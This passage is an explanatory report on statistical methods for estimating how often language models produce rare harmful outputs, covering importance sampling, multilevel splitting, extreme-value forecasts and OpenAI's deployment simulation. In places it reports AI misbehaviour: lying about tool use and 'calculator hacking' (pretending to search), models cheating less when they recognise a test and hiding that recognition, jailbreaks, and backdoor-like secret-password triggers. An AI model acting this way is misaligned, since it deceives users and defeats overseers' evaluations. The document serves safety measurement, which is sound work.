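Importance sampling gives a more reliable lower bound than upper bound on the probability of a harm. Because the weights are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the estimate has at most a 1 in k chance of being k or more times too high. So if the judge is right, and the tester picked the request before sampling, the true probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate with 95% confidence. There is no comparable upper bound without some independent reason to think that the proposal covers the harmful answers. A high estimate can therefore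 support a claim that a developer should have expected the harm, but a low estimate is much weaker support for a claim that the developer had no reason to expect it.

In the extreme case, the judge flags none of the proposal's answers and the estimate is exactly zero, as apparently happened with Qwen2.5-7B and the original gender question. This zero sets no limit on the model's harm probability. By the rule of three, a thousand clean answers put the harm probability below 0.3% only for the distribution they were sampled from, which here is the proposal. Yang and colleagues treat a zero as an infinite error when they score an estimator, which seems right because the measurement has failed.

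Their experiments are the best evidence that the method can work for much rarer events. They needed events whose true probabilities they could find without having to observe them, so they mostly used the appearance of a particular token in a continuation of up to 50 tokens. At every step, the model assigns that token a probability, even if it generates a different one. Averaging those probabilities over ordinary runs, counting only the steps before the token first appears, gives accurate reference values down to one in a billion. They then trained a proposal by changing the model's weights, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

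After training, 95% of estimates made with 128 samples each fell within a factor of about 15 of the true probability, on average across 60 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million. Where three given tokens all had to appear in any order, the method was at best only 196 times more efficient than naive sampling, or 11 times once training was included. For the more common of these events, training used more compute than it saved. These results all come from GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model. A harm that only a judge model can recognise gives a much poorer training signal, and establishing its true probability at these levels takes too much compute. Yang and colleagues caution that roughly equal weights do not show that the proposal has covered the harmful answers missing from the sample.

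### Sampling prompts instead of answers

Everything so far holds the prompt fixed. That is no help with a chatbot that is safe except on one prompt in 10 million, because no amount of sampling answers to the other prompts will turn up the bad one. The same algebra works for prompts, however. If G(x) is a proposal distribution over prompts and D(x) the input distribution, each result gets the weight D(x) / G(x), and the average estimates the population harm rate:

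R̂ = (1/n) Σ_i [D(x_i) / G(x_i)] · h(x_i, y_i)

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* credits Wu and Hilton with formalizing low-probability estimation for language models. Wu and Hilton gave each method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for naive sampling to find most of their target tokens even once, and compared the results with the true frequencies. They built two importance samplers. The first calculates how much each possible token at each position in the prompt raises, on average, the model's score for the target. It then samples the helpful tokens more often, choosing the token at each position independently. The second takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring prompts with a high score for the target, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

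The simpler sampler did better on a one-layer model, but the random walk did better on a four-layer one, presumably because larger models depend more on such combinations. On the four-layer model, the random walk had an average error score of 1.48 and the simpler sampler 1.92, where zero is perfect. A well-chosen constant guess, used as a stand-in for naive sampling, scored 2.62.

Both samplers have to find prompts that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a kind of scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but the hash's probability is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random. A model that misbehaved only when given a secret password would be similarly hard to search, and importance sampling would probably return zero.

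Their third method, quadratic logit decomposition, avoids the search. It records the model's internal state just before the output for about 65,000 random prompts, splits each state into two parts, and recombines every first part with every second part. This yields about 4.3 billion artificial states, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is not quite true, and with more samples its accuracy levelled off below that of the importance samplers. It scored 2.16 on the four-layer model.

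Kim and colleagues apply the cross-entropy method to prompts. Their prompts are versions of a school arithmetic problem with blanks for the names and numbers, which can be filled in about 100,000 ways. They start by filling the blanks uniformly at random. In each of ten rounds, they run the model, keep the problems it got wrong, and shift each blank's distribution a tenth of the way towards the values in those problems. At the end, they mix some of the uniform distribution back in. If it makes up 10% of the mixture, no importance weight can exceed 10. This bound is much stronger than the one from mixing token by token, because it applies once to the whole prompt.

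They measured failure rates between about 0.1% and 0.01%, mostly to within a few percent. On one problem template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%, a difference that an ordinary benchmark would miss. The "five nines" in their title means one failure in 100,000, and the measured rates are ten to a hundred times higher. Where a model never failed in a million samples, they report only an upper bound of about 5 in a million.

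The method's advantage over uniform sampling depended on how tightly the failures clustered. At best, it needed 156 times fewer runs, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where a failure meant that the most common of 16 answers was wrong. With four answers instead of 16, it needed only 1.06 times fewer runs on the same template, which is almost no improvement. Voting removes scattered errors and leaves systematic ones. Chatbot users normally get one answer with no vote, and Kim and colleagues expect their method to be less effective in that case.

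The studies differ a good deal in what they varied and in how rare an event they could check:

| Study | What the proposal changes | Event | Rarest probability checked independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Prompts | One chosen token | About 1 in a billion |
| Kim and colleagues | Names and numbers in prompts | Wrong answer by majority vote | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Angell and colleagues | Answers | Harmful answer, according to a judge | About 1 in 10,000 |
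| Yang and colleagues | Answers | Chosen tokens or a profanity score | About 1 in a billion |

The only study in the table that measures dangerous answers is among those with the shallowest check. The two prompt studies could calculate D(x) because they defined the input distribution, but nobody has a formula for the probability that a member of the public will type a given sentence. A developer could sample real prompts from its logs and estimate the harm probability of each. This would cover the variation in answers but still miss the very rare prompts.

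### Who can run these tests

To compute the importance weight of an answer, the tester needs the probability that the original model assigns to each token in it. Steering or retraining the model also requires access to its parameters. A developer has both, but an injured user's expert witness who can reach a closed model only through its chat window has neither. For such a model, the developer may be the only party that could have made the estimate before the harm. Importance sampling over prompts can require less access. Kim and colleagues reweight only prompts, so they needed only the answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

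The tests on harmful answers also used much more limited systems than current products. Angell and colleagues tested models of up to about 14 billion parameters on single questions, and none of the models reasoned at length before answering. They describe how to extend the formula to conversations, where the weights from every turn are multiplied together and the tester must also model what the user would type next. For a reasoning model, the weights for its hidden reasoning are multiplied in too. Multiplying more weights together makes the final weights more likely to be uneven, so the method could be hard to extend to agents that write thousands of tokens per task.

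Some newer methods don't need an altered model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift sampling effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to become harmful. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs only a model's replies, and they have tried it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both methods approach the rare event in stages.

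## Can splitting a rare event into steps reach rarer harms and closed models?

Multilevel splitting treats a one-in-a-million event as a sequence of six one-in-ten events, each of which is easy to measure. It doesn't require an altered copy of the model, so a tester can use it on closed models. But the tester needs a score for how close a harmless answer is to a harmful one, and many harms have no obvious score.

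### Six steps of one in ten

The tester starts with a severity score s(y), such as a judge's rating of each answer from 0 to 1, and decides what score counts as harmful. The procedure is then:

1. Draw 1,000 answers from the model and score them.
2. Set a threshold at the score that the top 10% reach, and discard the other answers.
3. Copy the 100 survivors until there are 1,000 answers again.
4. Vary the copies by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that proposes random changes and accepts or rejects each one by a fixed rule. The rule rejects any change that takes an answer below the threshold. It accepts the others at rates that keep the copies distributed like the model's own answers above the threshold.
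5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches the harmful score.

If the thresholds are L_1 < L_2 < … < L_K, and L_K is the harmful score, then

p = Pr[ s ≥ L_1 ] · Pr[ s ≥ L_2, given s ≥ L_1 ] · … · Pr[ s ≥ L_K, given s ≥ L_(K−1) ]

Each factor is the share of answers that survive one level. If reaching the harm takes six levels and a tenth of the answers survive each one, the estimate is 0.1^6, or one in a million, and takes about 6,000 evaluations.

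With 1,000 independent answers, a share of 0.1 has a relative error of √(0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000)), about 9.5%. The squares of the errors add up, so six levels give √6 × 9.5%, about 23%. The cost rises with the number of zeros in the probability, while the cost of naive sampling rises with the rarity itself:

| True probability | Evaluations with splitting | Idealised relative error | Naive samples for the same error |
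|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 16% | 37,000 |
| 1 in a million | 6,000 | 23% | 18.5 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 7,000 | 25% | 159 million |
| 1 in a billion | 9,000 | 28% | 12 billion |

Real errors are larger because each new set of 1,000 answers comes from only 100 survivors, and the copies resemble each other. If every set after the first provided a third as much information as independent answers, the error for a one-in-a-million output would be about 38%.

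Engineers have long used a version of splitting called subset simulation to estimate how often structures fail. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times too high, provided that no level's estimate is too high on average. It proves no matching limit on how much too low the estimate can be. A high estimate is therefore more trustworthy than a low one, as with importance sampling.

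### Splitting inside the model

Text is hard to change by small random amounts, because swapping one word can alter a model's output completely or not at all. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu therefore change the 512 numbers that make up the model's internal state just before the output. They reuse Wu and Hilton's single-token test on models of one, two and four layers, with targets as rare as one in a billion.

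The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, so it rises smoothly and passes zero when the target becomes the most likely token. The method keeps 2,000 internal states and carries the top 40% forward at each level, so a one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 levels.

Varying the states correctly requires knowing how common each state is. Parulekar and Liu fitted a formula to the states that 65,536 prompts produced, and the estimates depend heavily on how that formula treats extreme values. When they checked 12 targets on the hardest type of prompt, their formula gave one estimate that was at least 1,000 times too low, while a bell curve gave 11. Some of the extreme states may also be impossible for any prompt to produce.

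The importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest targets. Quadratic logit decomposition, which recombines parts of recorded states, never returned zero, but it tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest events. Splitting's estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more, and splitting took 300 to 400 times as long as quadratic logit decomposition.

### When an underestimate costs more

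Which of these methods is best depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule that makes this choice explicit. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the penalty is

p^(α−2) · ∫ (t − p) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂

The factor in front makes the same relative error cost about the same at any rarity, and the small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The setting α controls the balance between the two kinds of error. Ignoring ε, the penalties are:

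| Estimate | Penalty at α = 1.5 | Penalty at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

At α = 1.5, which penalizes the two errors equally, splitting had an average penalty of 17 on the one-layer model, compared with 67 for quadratic logit decomposition. On the four-layer model, the averages were 28 and 47, and on the two-layer model the methods nearly tied. At α = 2, the ranking reversed on all three models. On the one-layer model, splitting averaged 670 and quadratic logit decomposition averaged 8, because a few very low estimates dominated splitting's average.

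The rule is "proper", meaning the true probability always gets the lowest penalty, so nobody gains by exaggerating. But when every available method makes mistakes, one that overestimates can still get the lowest penalty among them. A developer who wants to know whether to expect a harm has reason to choose a high α, whatever weight a court would give to an underestimate.

The reference values are uncertain because a one-in-a-billion token appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs used to estimate the true frequencies. When Parulekar and Liu dropped targets with fewer than 20 appearances, splitting no longer consistently performed best at α = 1.5.

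### Testing a model through its replies

Eshra and colleagues apply subset simulation using only the prompts they send and the replies they get. They need prompts they can change gradually, so they build an artificial input distribution. They draw 200 random numbers, convert them into 40 positions among the word representations of a small "surrogate" model, and take the token nearest each position. A small change to the numbers makes a small change to the prompt. The resulting strings of tokens may not form sentences.

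They measured two failures that waste computing power: excessive length, usually a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, and degenerate repetition, where a reply keeps reusing the same short sequences. Both can naturally be scored by degree. They tested ten open models on both failures, and two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only on length. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the length thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118 and finally 20,000. The estimated probability was 3.4 in 10,000, from 3,700 queries, whereas the same number of naive samples would have produced about one such reply. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%.

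The estimates for the open models ranged from about 0.04% to 100%. In 16 of the 40 tests on those models, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts triggered the failure, so splitting was unnecessary.

Changing the surrogate changes the prompts and can greatly change the result. One Nemotron model wrote excessively long replies to 54.5% of prompts built from its own word representations, but to only 0.93% of those built from a small Qwen model's. Eshra and colleagues describe their results as "controlled reference measures", useful for comparing models on the same prompts, not estimates of how often such outputs occur in deployment. Real users don't choose prompts this way. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that those prompts were very unlike ordinary traffic.

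The study therefore shows that an outsider, such as an expert witness without access to the model's parameters, can run splitting on a closed commercial model. It doesn't show that the method works on such a model for very rare or dangerous answers. The lowest estimate for a commercial model was about one in 4,300. Eshra and colleagues compared repeated runs with direct sampling in four cases and found good agreement, but they make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

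### Tilting the model towards extreme answers

Dorman and colleagues also move towards the tail in stages, but without thresholds that discard answers. They keep the prompt fixed and sample from a "tilted" version of the model's distribution:

P_λ(y) = P(y) · e^(λ · s(y)) / Z(λ)

Here λ sets how strongly the distribution favours high scores, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The method cuts an existing answer at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It accepts the new answer if the score rises, and accepts it with probability e^(−λd) if the score falls by d. It increases λ gradually, then combines the samples from all values of λ and reweights them to recover the original probabilities.

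Their model, TinyStories-8M, has only 8 million parameters and writes children's stories. They asked how often its text is very hard to read, and how often its text is unusually likely or unlikely under the model's own probabilities. With about 400 million tokens for each question, the method reached probabilities orders of magnitude below those naive sampling could reach with the same number.

The least readable texts included a story about a friend named "Trurururu", in which the syllable "ru" repeats dozens of times. The model gave some of these texts a fairly high probability, although nothing similar appears in its training stories. Sampling from the tail can therefore uncover a kind of failure that we would not expect from the training data.

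However, a small story-writing model has no trained refusals to overcome, and readability is much easier to score than danger. Dorman and colleagues also had no independent true values for the rarest texts. When they doubled the number of sampling steps, some estimates in the tail changed by nearly their own size, so they trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates. Strongly tilted runs often got stuck on one repetitive text, because almost any new ending lowered its score.

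Liu and colleagues search for toxic stories using weighted ensemble, a method from physical simulation. In the method's standard form, the tester copies a promising unfinished run and divides its statistical weight among the copies. With a language model, each copy of a half-written answer can continue with different random tokens, so the copies diverge without being rewritten.

Dorman and colleagues' method needs no access to a model's parameters either, as long as the model itself writes the new endings. But the tester must be able to make the model continue a half-written answer, which not every chat service allows.

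### When harm gives no warning

All these methods need a score that rises before the harm occurs. Dorman and colleagues explain that a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't work, because it has no intermediate values to aim for. In the one-in-a-million example, the first 1,000 answers would almost certainly all score zero, so the tester would have no top tenth to keep and would be back to naive sampling. Dorman and colleagues suggest a substitute score, such as a count of words that tend to appear in unsafe text. This count could mislead, because a refusal may repeat the alarming words in the request.

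Even with a finely graded score, splitting can miss a kind of harmful answer that no mildly bad answer resembles, because small changes to the survivors will probably never lead to it. The estimate then leaves that kind out, and repeated runs give the same low figure. A secret password that triggers misbehaviour would probably defeat both splitting and importance sampling, because a nearly correct password may score no higher than a random word.

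Refusals could be difficult for the same reason. A model's first few tokens often determine whether it complies, so there may be few answers halfway between a refusal and a dangerous reply. A score based on the model's internal state might still capture differences that don't appear in the text.

Wang and colleagues learn such a score from examples. They feed each answer to Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text, and use its internal state to measure how close the answer is to known jailbreaks. The share of failures must rise with the score. In their test on distorted images of handwritten digits, a badly set threshold made conventional subset simulation overestimate the failure rate, at 0.96% when the true rate was 0.40%.

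For jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The score had to be recalibrated for each type of attack. When the calibration from one type was used for another, estimates were off by about 42%, and recalibrating cut this to 2.9%. Recalibrating requires labelled examples for that type of attack, so a developer can't do it for a type it has never seen.

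Between 5% and 25% of the attacks succeeded, so these jailbreaks were also not rare. Wang and colleagues made them rare by assuming that as few as one user in 1,000 is an attacker and multiplying the two rates. Their result is evidence that a learned score can recognise familiar jailbreaks, but it does not show whether splitting could find a harmful answer that the model gives once in a million times.

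## Can a small test or past traffic forecast harm at deployment scale?

Importance sampling and multilevel splitting estimate how often a harm occurs for prompts the tester has already chosen or defined. A developer deciding whether to release a model also has to consider prompts nobody has sent yet. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, can extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskier ones that a larger deployment will probably contain. Deployment simulation reruns past users' conversations on the new model and counts how often it misbehaves. Both methods have made fairly accurate forecasts within a limited range, but the published tests don't come close to covering rates as low as one in 10 million conversations.

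### The riskiest prompt in a hundred thousand

A deployment with 100,000 prompts will probably include some that are more likely to produce harmful output than any in a test of 1,000 prompts of the same kind. Jones and colleagues forecast how much more likely, much as hydrologists use a few decades of river levels to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood.

They convert each prompt's harm probability p into a score:

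ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and one half has 0.37. Now let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For many kinds of random quantity, the highest of a large number of draws approximately follows the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a value of x or less is exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)), where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, the chance of exceeding it is very nearly e^(−(x−μ)/β), and the logarithm of that is a straight line. So for the highest scores,

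ln S(ψ) ≈ a·ψ + b, with a = −1/β and b = μ/β

The theory doesn't guarantee this line, because maxima can also follow two other families of distributions. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with model training, where the logarithm of the error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power grows. Searching through more prompts for the worst one is also a kind of optimization, so they expected a similar pattern.

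Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and putting this into the line gives

−ln n = a·Q(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The paper's formula should have ln n + b, but it is printed with ln n − b, which doesn't follow from the previous line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct form.

The whole forecast takes four steps:

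1. Estimate the harm probability of each of m test prompts and convert it into a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and treat the i-th highest as the level that a share i/(m + 1) of all prompts exceeds.
3. Fit a and b to those ten points by least squares.
4. Calculate Q(n) for the size of the deployment, and convert it back into a probability with p = exp(−e^(−Q)).

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a harm probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a harm probability above one in 10,000. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For n = 100,000, the score is −1.41, which corresponds to a harm probability of 1.7%. Reversing the sign of b would give 99.6%.

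| Share of prompts | Harm probability they exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 in a million | 6.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 45% |

In powers of ten, the exponent shrank by a third, from −6 to −4, when the prompts became ten times rarer. On the line, it shrinks by a third again with every further factor of ten.

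If the line held for even the rarest prompts, the riskiest 1% of prompts would alone produce about 1.3 harmful answers per million conversations. About nine-tenths of those would come from prompts rarer than one in 1,000, so a test of 1,000 prompts would contain few or none of the prompts responsible for most of the harm. But the forecast is sensitive to the measurements. Halving the one-in-1,000 figure would lower the forecast for one in 100,000 from 1.7% to 0.6%, and doubling it would raise the forecast to 3.9%.

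### How accurate the extrapolations were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, using 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, they had a version of Claude trained only to be helpful write 100,000 prompts that might draw out the answer. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest harm probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

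To save computation, most of these experiments defined "harm" as one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. A model can compute the probability of a given sentence in a single pass, without sampling, which makes it practical to check very small probabilities. But this definition leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those outside the factor of ten must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer using the method once would not know whether its own forecast was one of these. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

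A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real harm. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword from the dangerous answer. Forecasts of the highest probability that any deployment prompt would produce such an answer were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. When no test prompt had a probability of at least 50% but a deployment prompt did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. But these probabilities were high enough to estimate by counting sampled answers, and the deployments contained at most 10,000 prompts.

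All the models date from 2024, so the error rates may not hold for current ones. The largest deployment in the study was at most about 1,000 times the size of the test. Forecasting the example chatbot's billion conversations from 1,000 test prompts would mean extending the line by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend that far, but they had no way to check.

### New wordings of familiar requests

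Angell and colleagues objected to the fixed sentences, and used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer instead. They took all 7,725 of their paraphrases, 25 for each request, and randomly assigned 30% to a test set and 70% to a stand-in for deployment. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose harm probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

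1 − F(τ)^n

Predictions based on an estimate of F from the test set closely matched the deployment set at several thresholds. So the spread of harm probabilities across many wordings can be quite predictable, even though the probability for a single wording is a poor guide to the next.

The test was easy because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set, and the random split almost certainly gave the test set some paraphrases of every request. The result is therefore good evidence about new wordings of requests that a developer has already thought of, but weak evidence about requests the developer hasn't thought of or about a deployment thousands of times larger.

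### Why the line misses

Schwarzer and Niekum explain why the straight-line forecast can be too high or too low. One cause of overestimates is the ranking in the second step. In a test of 100 prompts, the method assumes that one prompt in 101 would exceed the highest score. The true fraction is usually smaller, with a geometric mean of about one in 180. Scores therefore seem to rise faster with rarity than they do, and the forecast tends to be too high. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only about a third of their forecasts were too low.

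The tail may also curve away from the straight line used for the forecast. The forecast will be too low if scores rise faster than the line as prompts get rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly.

The worst underestimates occur when a whole kind of prompt is missing from the test. Suppose that one user in 100,000 uses a certain trick to get past a model's refusals. A test of 1,000 prompts will probably miss the trick, while a deployment with a billion conversations will contain about 10,000 examples of it. The ten highest test scores then come from ordinary prompts, so even a carefully fitted line through them may not predict how the model responds to the trick.

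Forecasts were much less accurate for real prompts than for generated ones. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the other 2,050. Jones and colleagues generated the prompts for each question from a single set of instructions, so their small tests were probably less likely to miss a whole kind of prompt.

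### Training a model to have a predictable tail

As a remedy, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model to be easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, forecast the deployment's worst scores from the test, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

The main experiment is a game in which the model must never reveal a password. Most prompts are moderately effective attempts to extract it, but 0.32% are much stronger attacks. A test of 44 prompts therefore usually contains none of these stronger attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. The training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 for passwords the model had not seen in training. Simply training the model to leak less reduced the error by a factor of less than six. In a second experiment, where an agent had to cross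 a grid without stepping on traps, the training reduced the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for higher reward.

A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. To prevent this, the researchers' main method ignores any correction that would directly raise a prompt's risk score. When they trained without this safeguard in the password game, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. With the safeguard, the highest probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

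The largest model in the experiments had 8 billion parameters, and the new prompts in each experiment were of the same kinds as the training prompts. The method also needs a deployment-sized set of prompts during training, including examples of the rare attacks. Still, the experiments suggest that the choices a developer makes when building a model partly determine how well the developer can foresee its worst failures.

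### Replaying past conversations

Instead of extrapolating from a few prompts, a developer with an existing product can use the conversations it already has. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Draw a random sample of messages from recent users, with the conversation leading up to each one.
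2. Delete the old model's reply and have the unreleased model write a new one.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have a judge model count the known kinds, and use each rate as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations and compare.

The old product's traffic stands in for the new product's input distribution. The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content, help with violence and lying about tool use.

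The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They therefore could not have fitted the new forecasts to the results, but not all of the forecasts existed when OpenAI decided to release the model. The studies of earlier models were retrospective.

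The comparison uses the same judge before and after release. If the judge wrongly flags the same kinds of harmless reply both times, the forecast and the outcome will agree, but both will be wrong. Close agreement is therefore evidence that the simulation predicts how often the judge will flag replies, which may differ from the true rate of harm.

### Predicted and observed rates

It is easiest to predict whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common with the new model. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

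These percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation predicted 12 correctly and Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were ties, in which neither the old model nor the new one produced any extremist content in the test. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. The simulation therefore seems better at predicting the direction of change, but by less than the percentages suggest.

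Forecasting the actual rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, but using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 worked about as well. The simulation did better than these old rates in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, but a developer can't know before release which categories those will be. The forecasts registered before the release didn't significantly outperform either the old rates or Challenging Prompts.

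Some of the individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 were excellent and others were badly wrong. The rates below are per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Unsafe answers about self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
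| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted that its rate would fall sharply, but the rate more than tripled, making the forecast 21 times too low. To find out why, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic, which removed any difference in the prompts. Most of the largest errors remained, probably because the simulated replies came from different software than the real product uses. The team has since addressed this problem. With a perfect copy of the product's environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

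The simulation's failure to beat the old rates weakens the case for using it as a precise forecast. It also means that the developer's records of its previous model were already a decent guide to the next one. The simulation has a clearer advantage for misbehaviour with no history. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and in a retrospective test the automated search for new misbehaviour found it in the simulated replies.

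A model that uses tools is harder to simulate because its actions can change files or send messages. A separate study of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff used another model to make up the tools' responses. When this model could consult the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool use, a judge shown a real session and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

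### When the model recognises a test

A test is a poor basis for a forecast if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model to identify tests, and by having monitors read the model's written reasoning:

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real conversations | Conventional alignment tests |
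|---|---|---|
| The separate copy classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 98.9% or more |
| The reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| The reasoning discusses oversight | 0.12% | 62% to 76% |

The separate copy classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real conversations. The other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations. These results are among the best arguments for replaying real traffic, although the experiment covered only GPT-5.2 continuing its own old conversations. A new model might detect that it did not write the earlier replies.

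Written reasoning can also understate how often a model recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the AI policy institute IAPS, cites testing in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

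How recognising a test changes a model's behaviour depends on the model and on the test's apparent purpose. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results very tentative. If they hold up, an obvious test could understate the cheating rate of a model like Fable 5.2 by a factor of about five.

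Safety tests can also overstate how often a model misbehaves in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. So a developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that the true harm rate is always higher than the measured one.

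### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has its users' private conversations. To see what an outside auditor could do, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations, which volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the team used recent private data. Using the WildChat forecasts to pick which of two models would misbehave less gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

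Outsiders usually can't see a model's full written reasoning either. Without it, the average error for deceptive or otherwise misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant. An injured user's expert could therefore roughly estimate how common a type of failure is without the developer's records, if the model is still available. This approach has worked for ordinary chat with OpenAI's models, but Williams and colleagues caution that forecasts from WildChat may be less accurate for other companies' models because its conversations came from ChatGPT.

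### Failures too rare to replay

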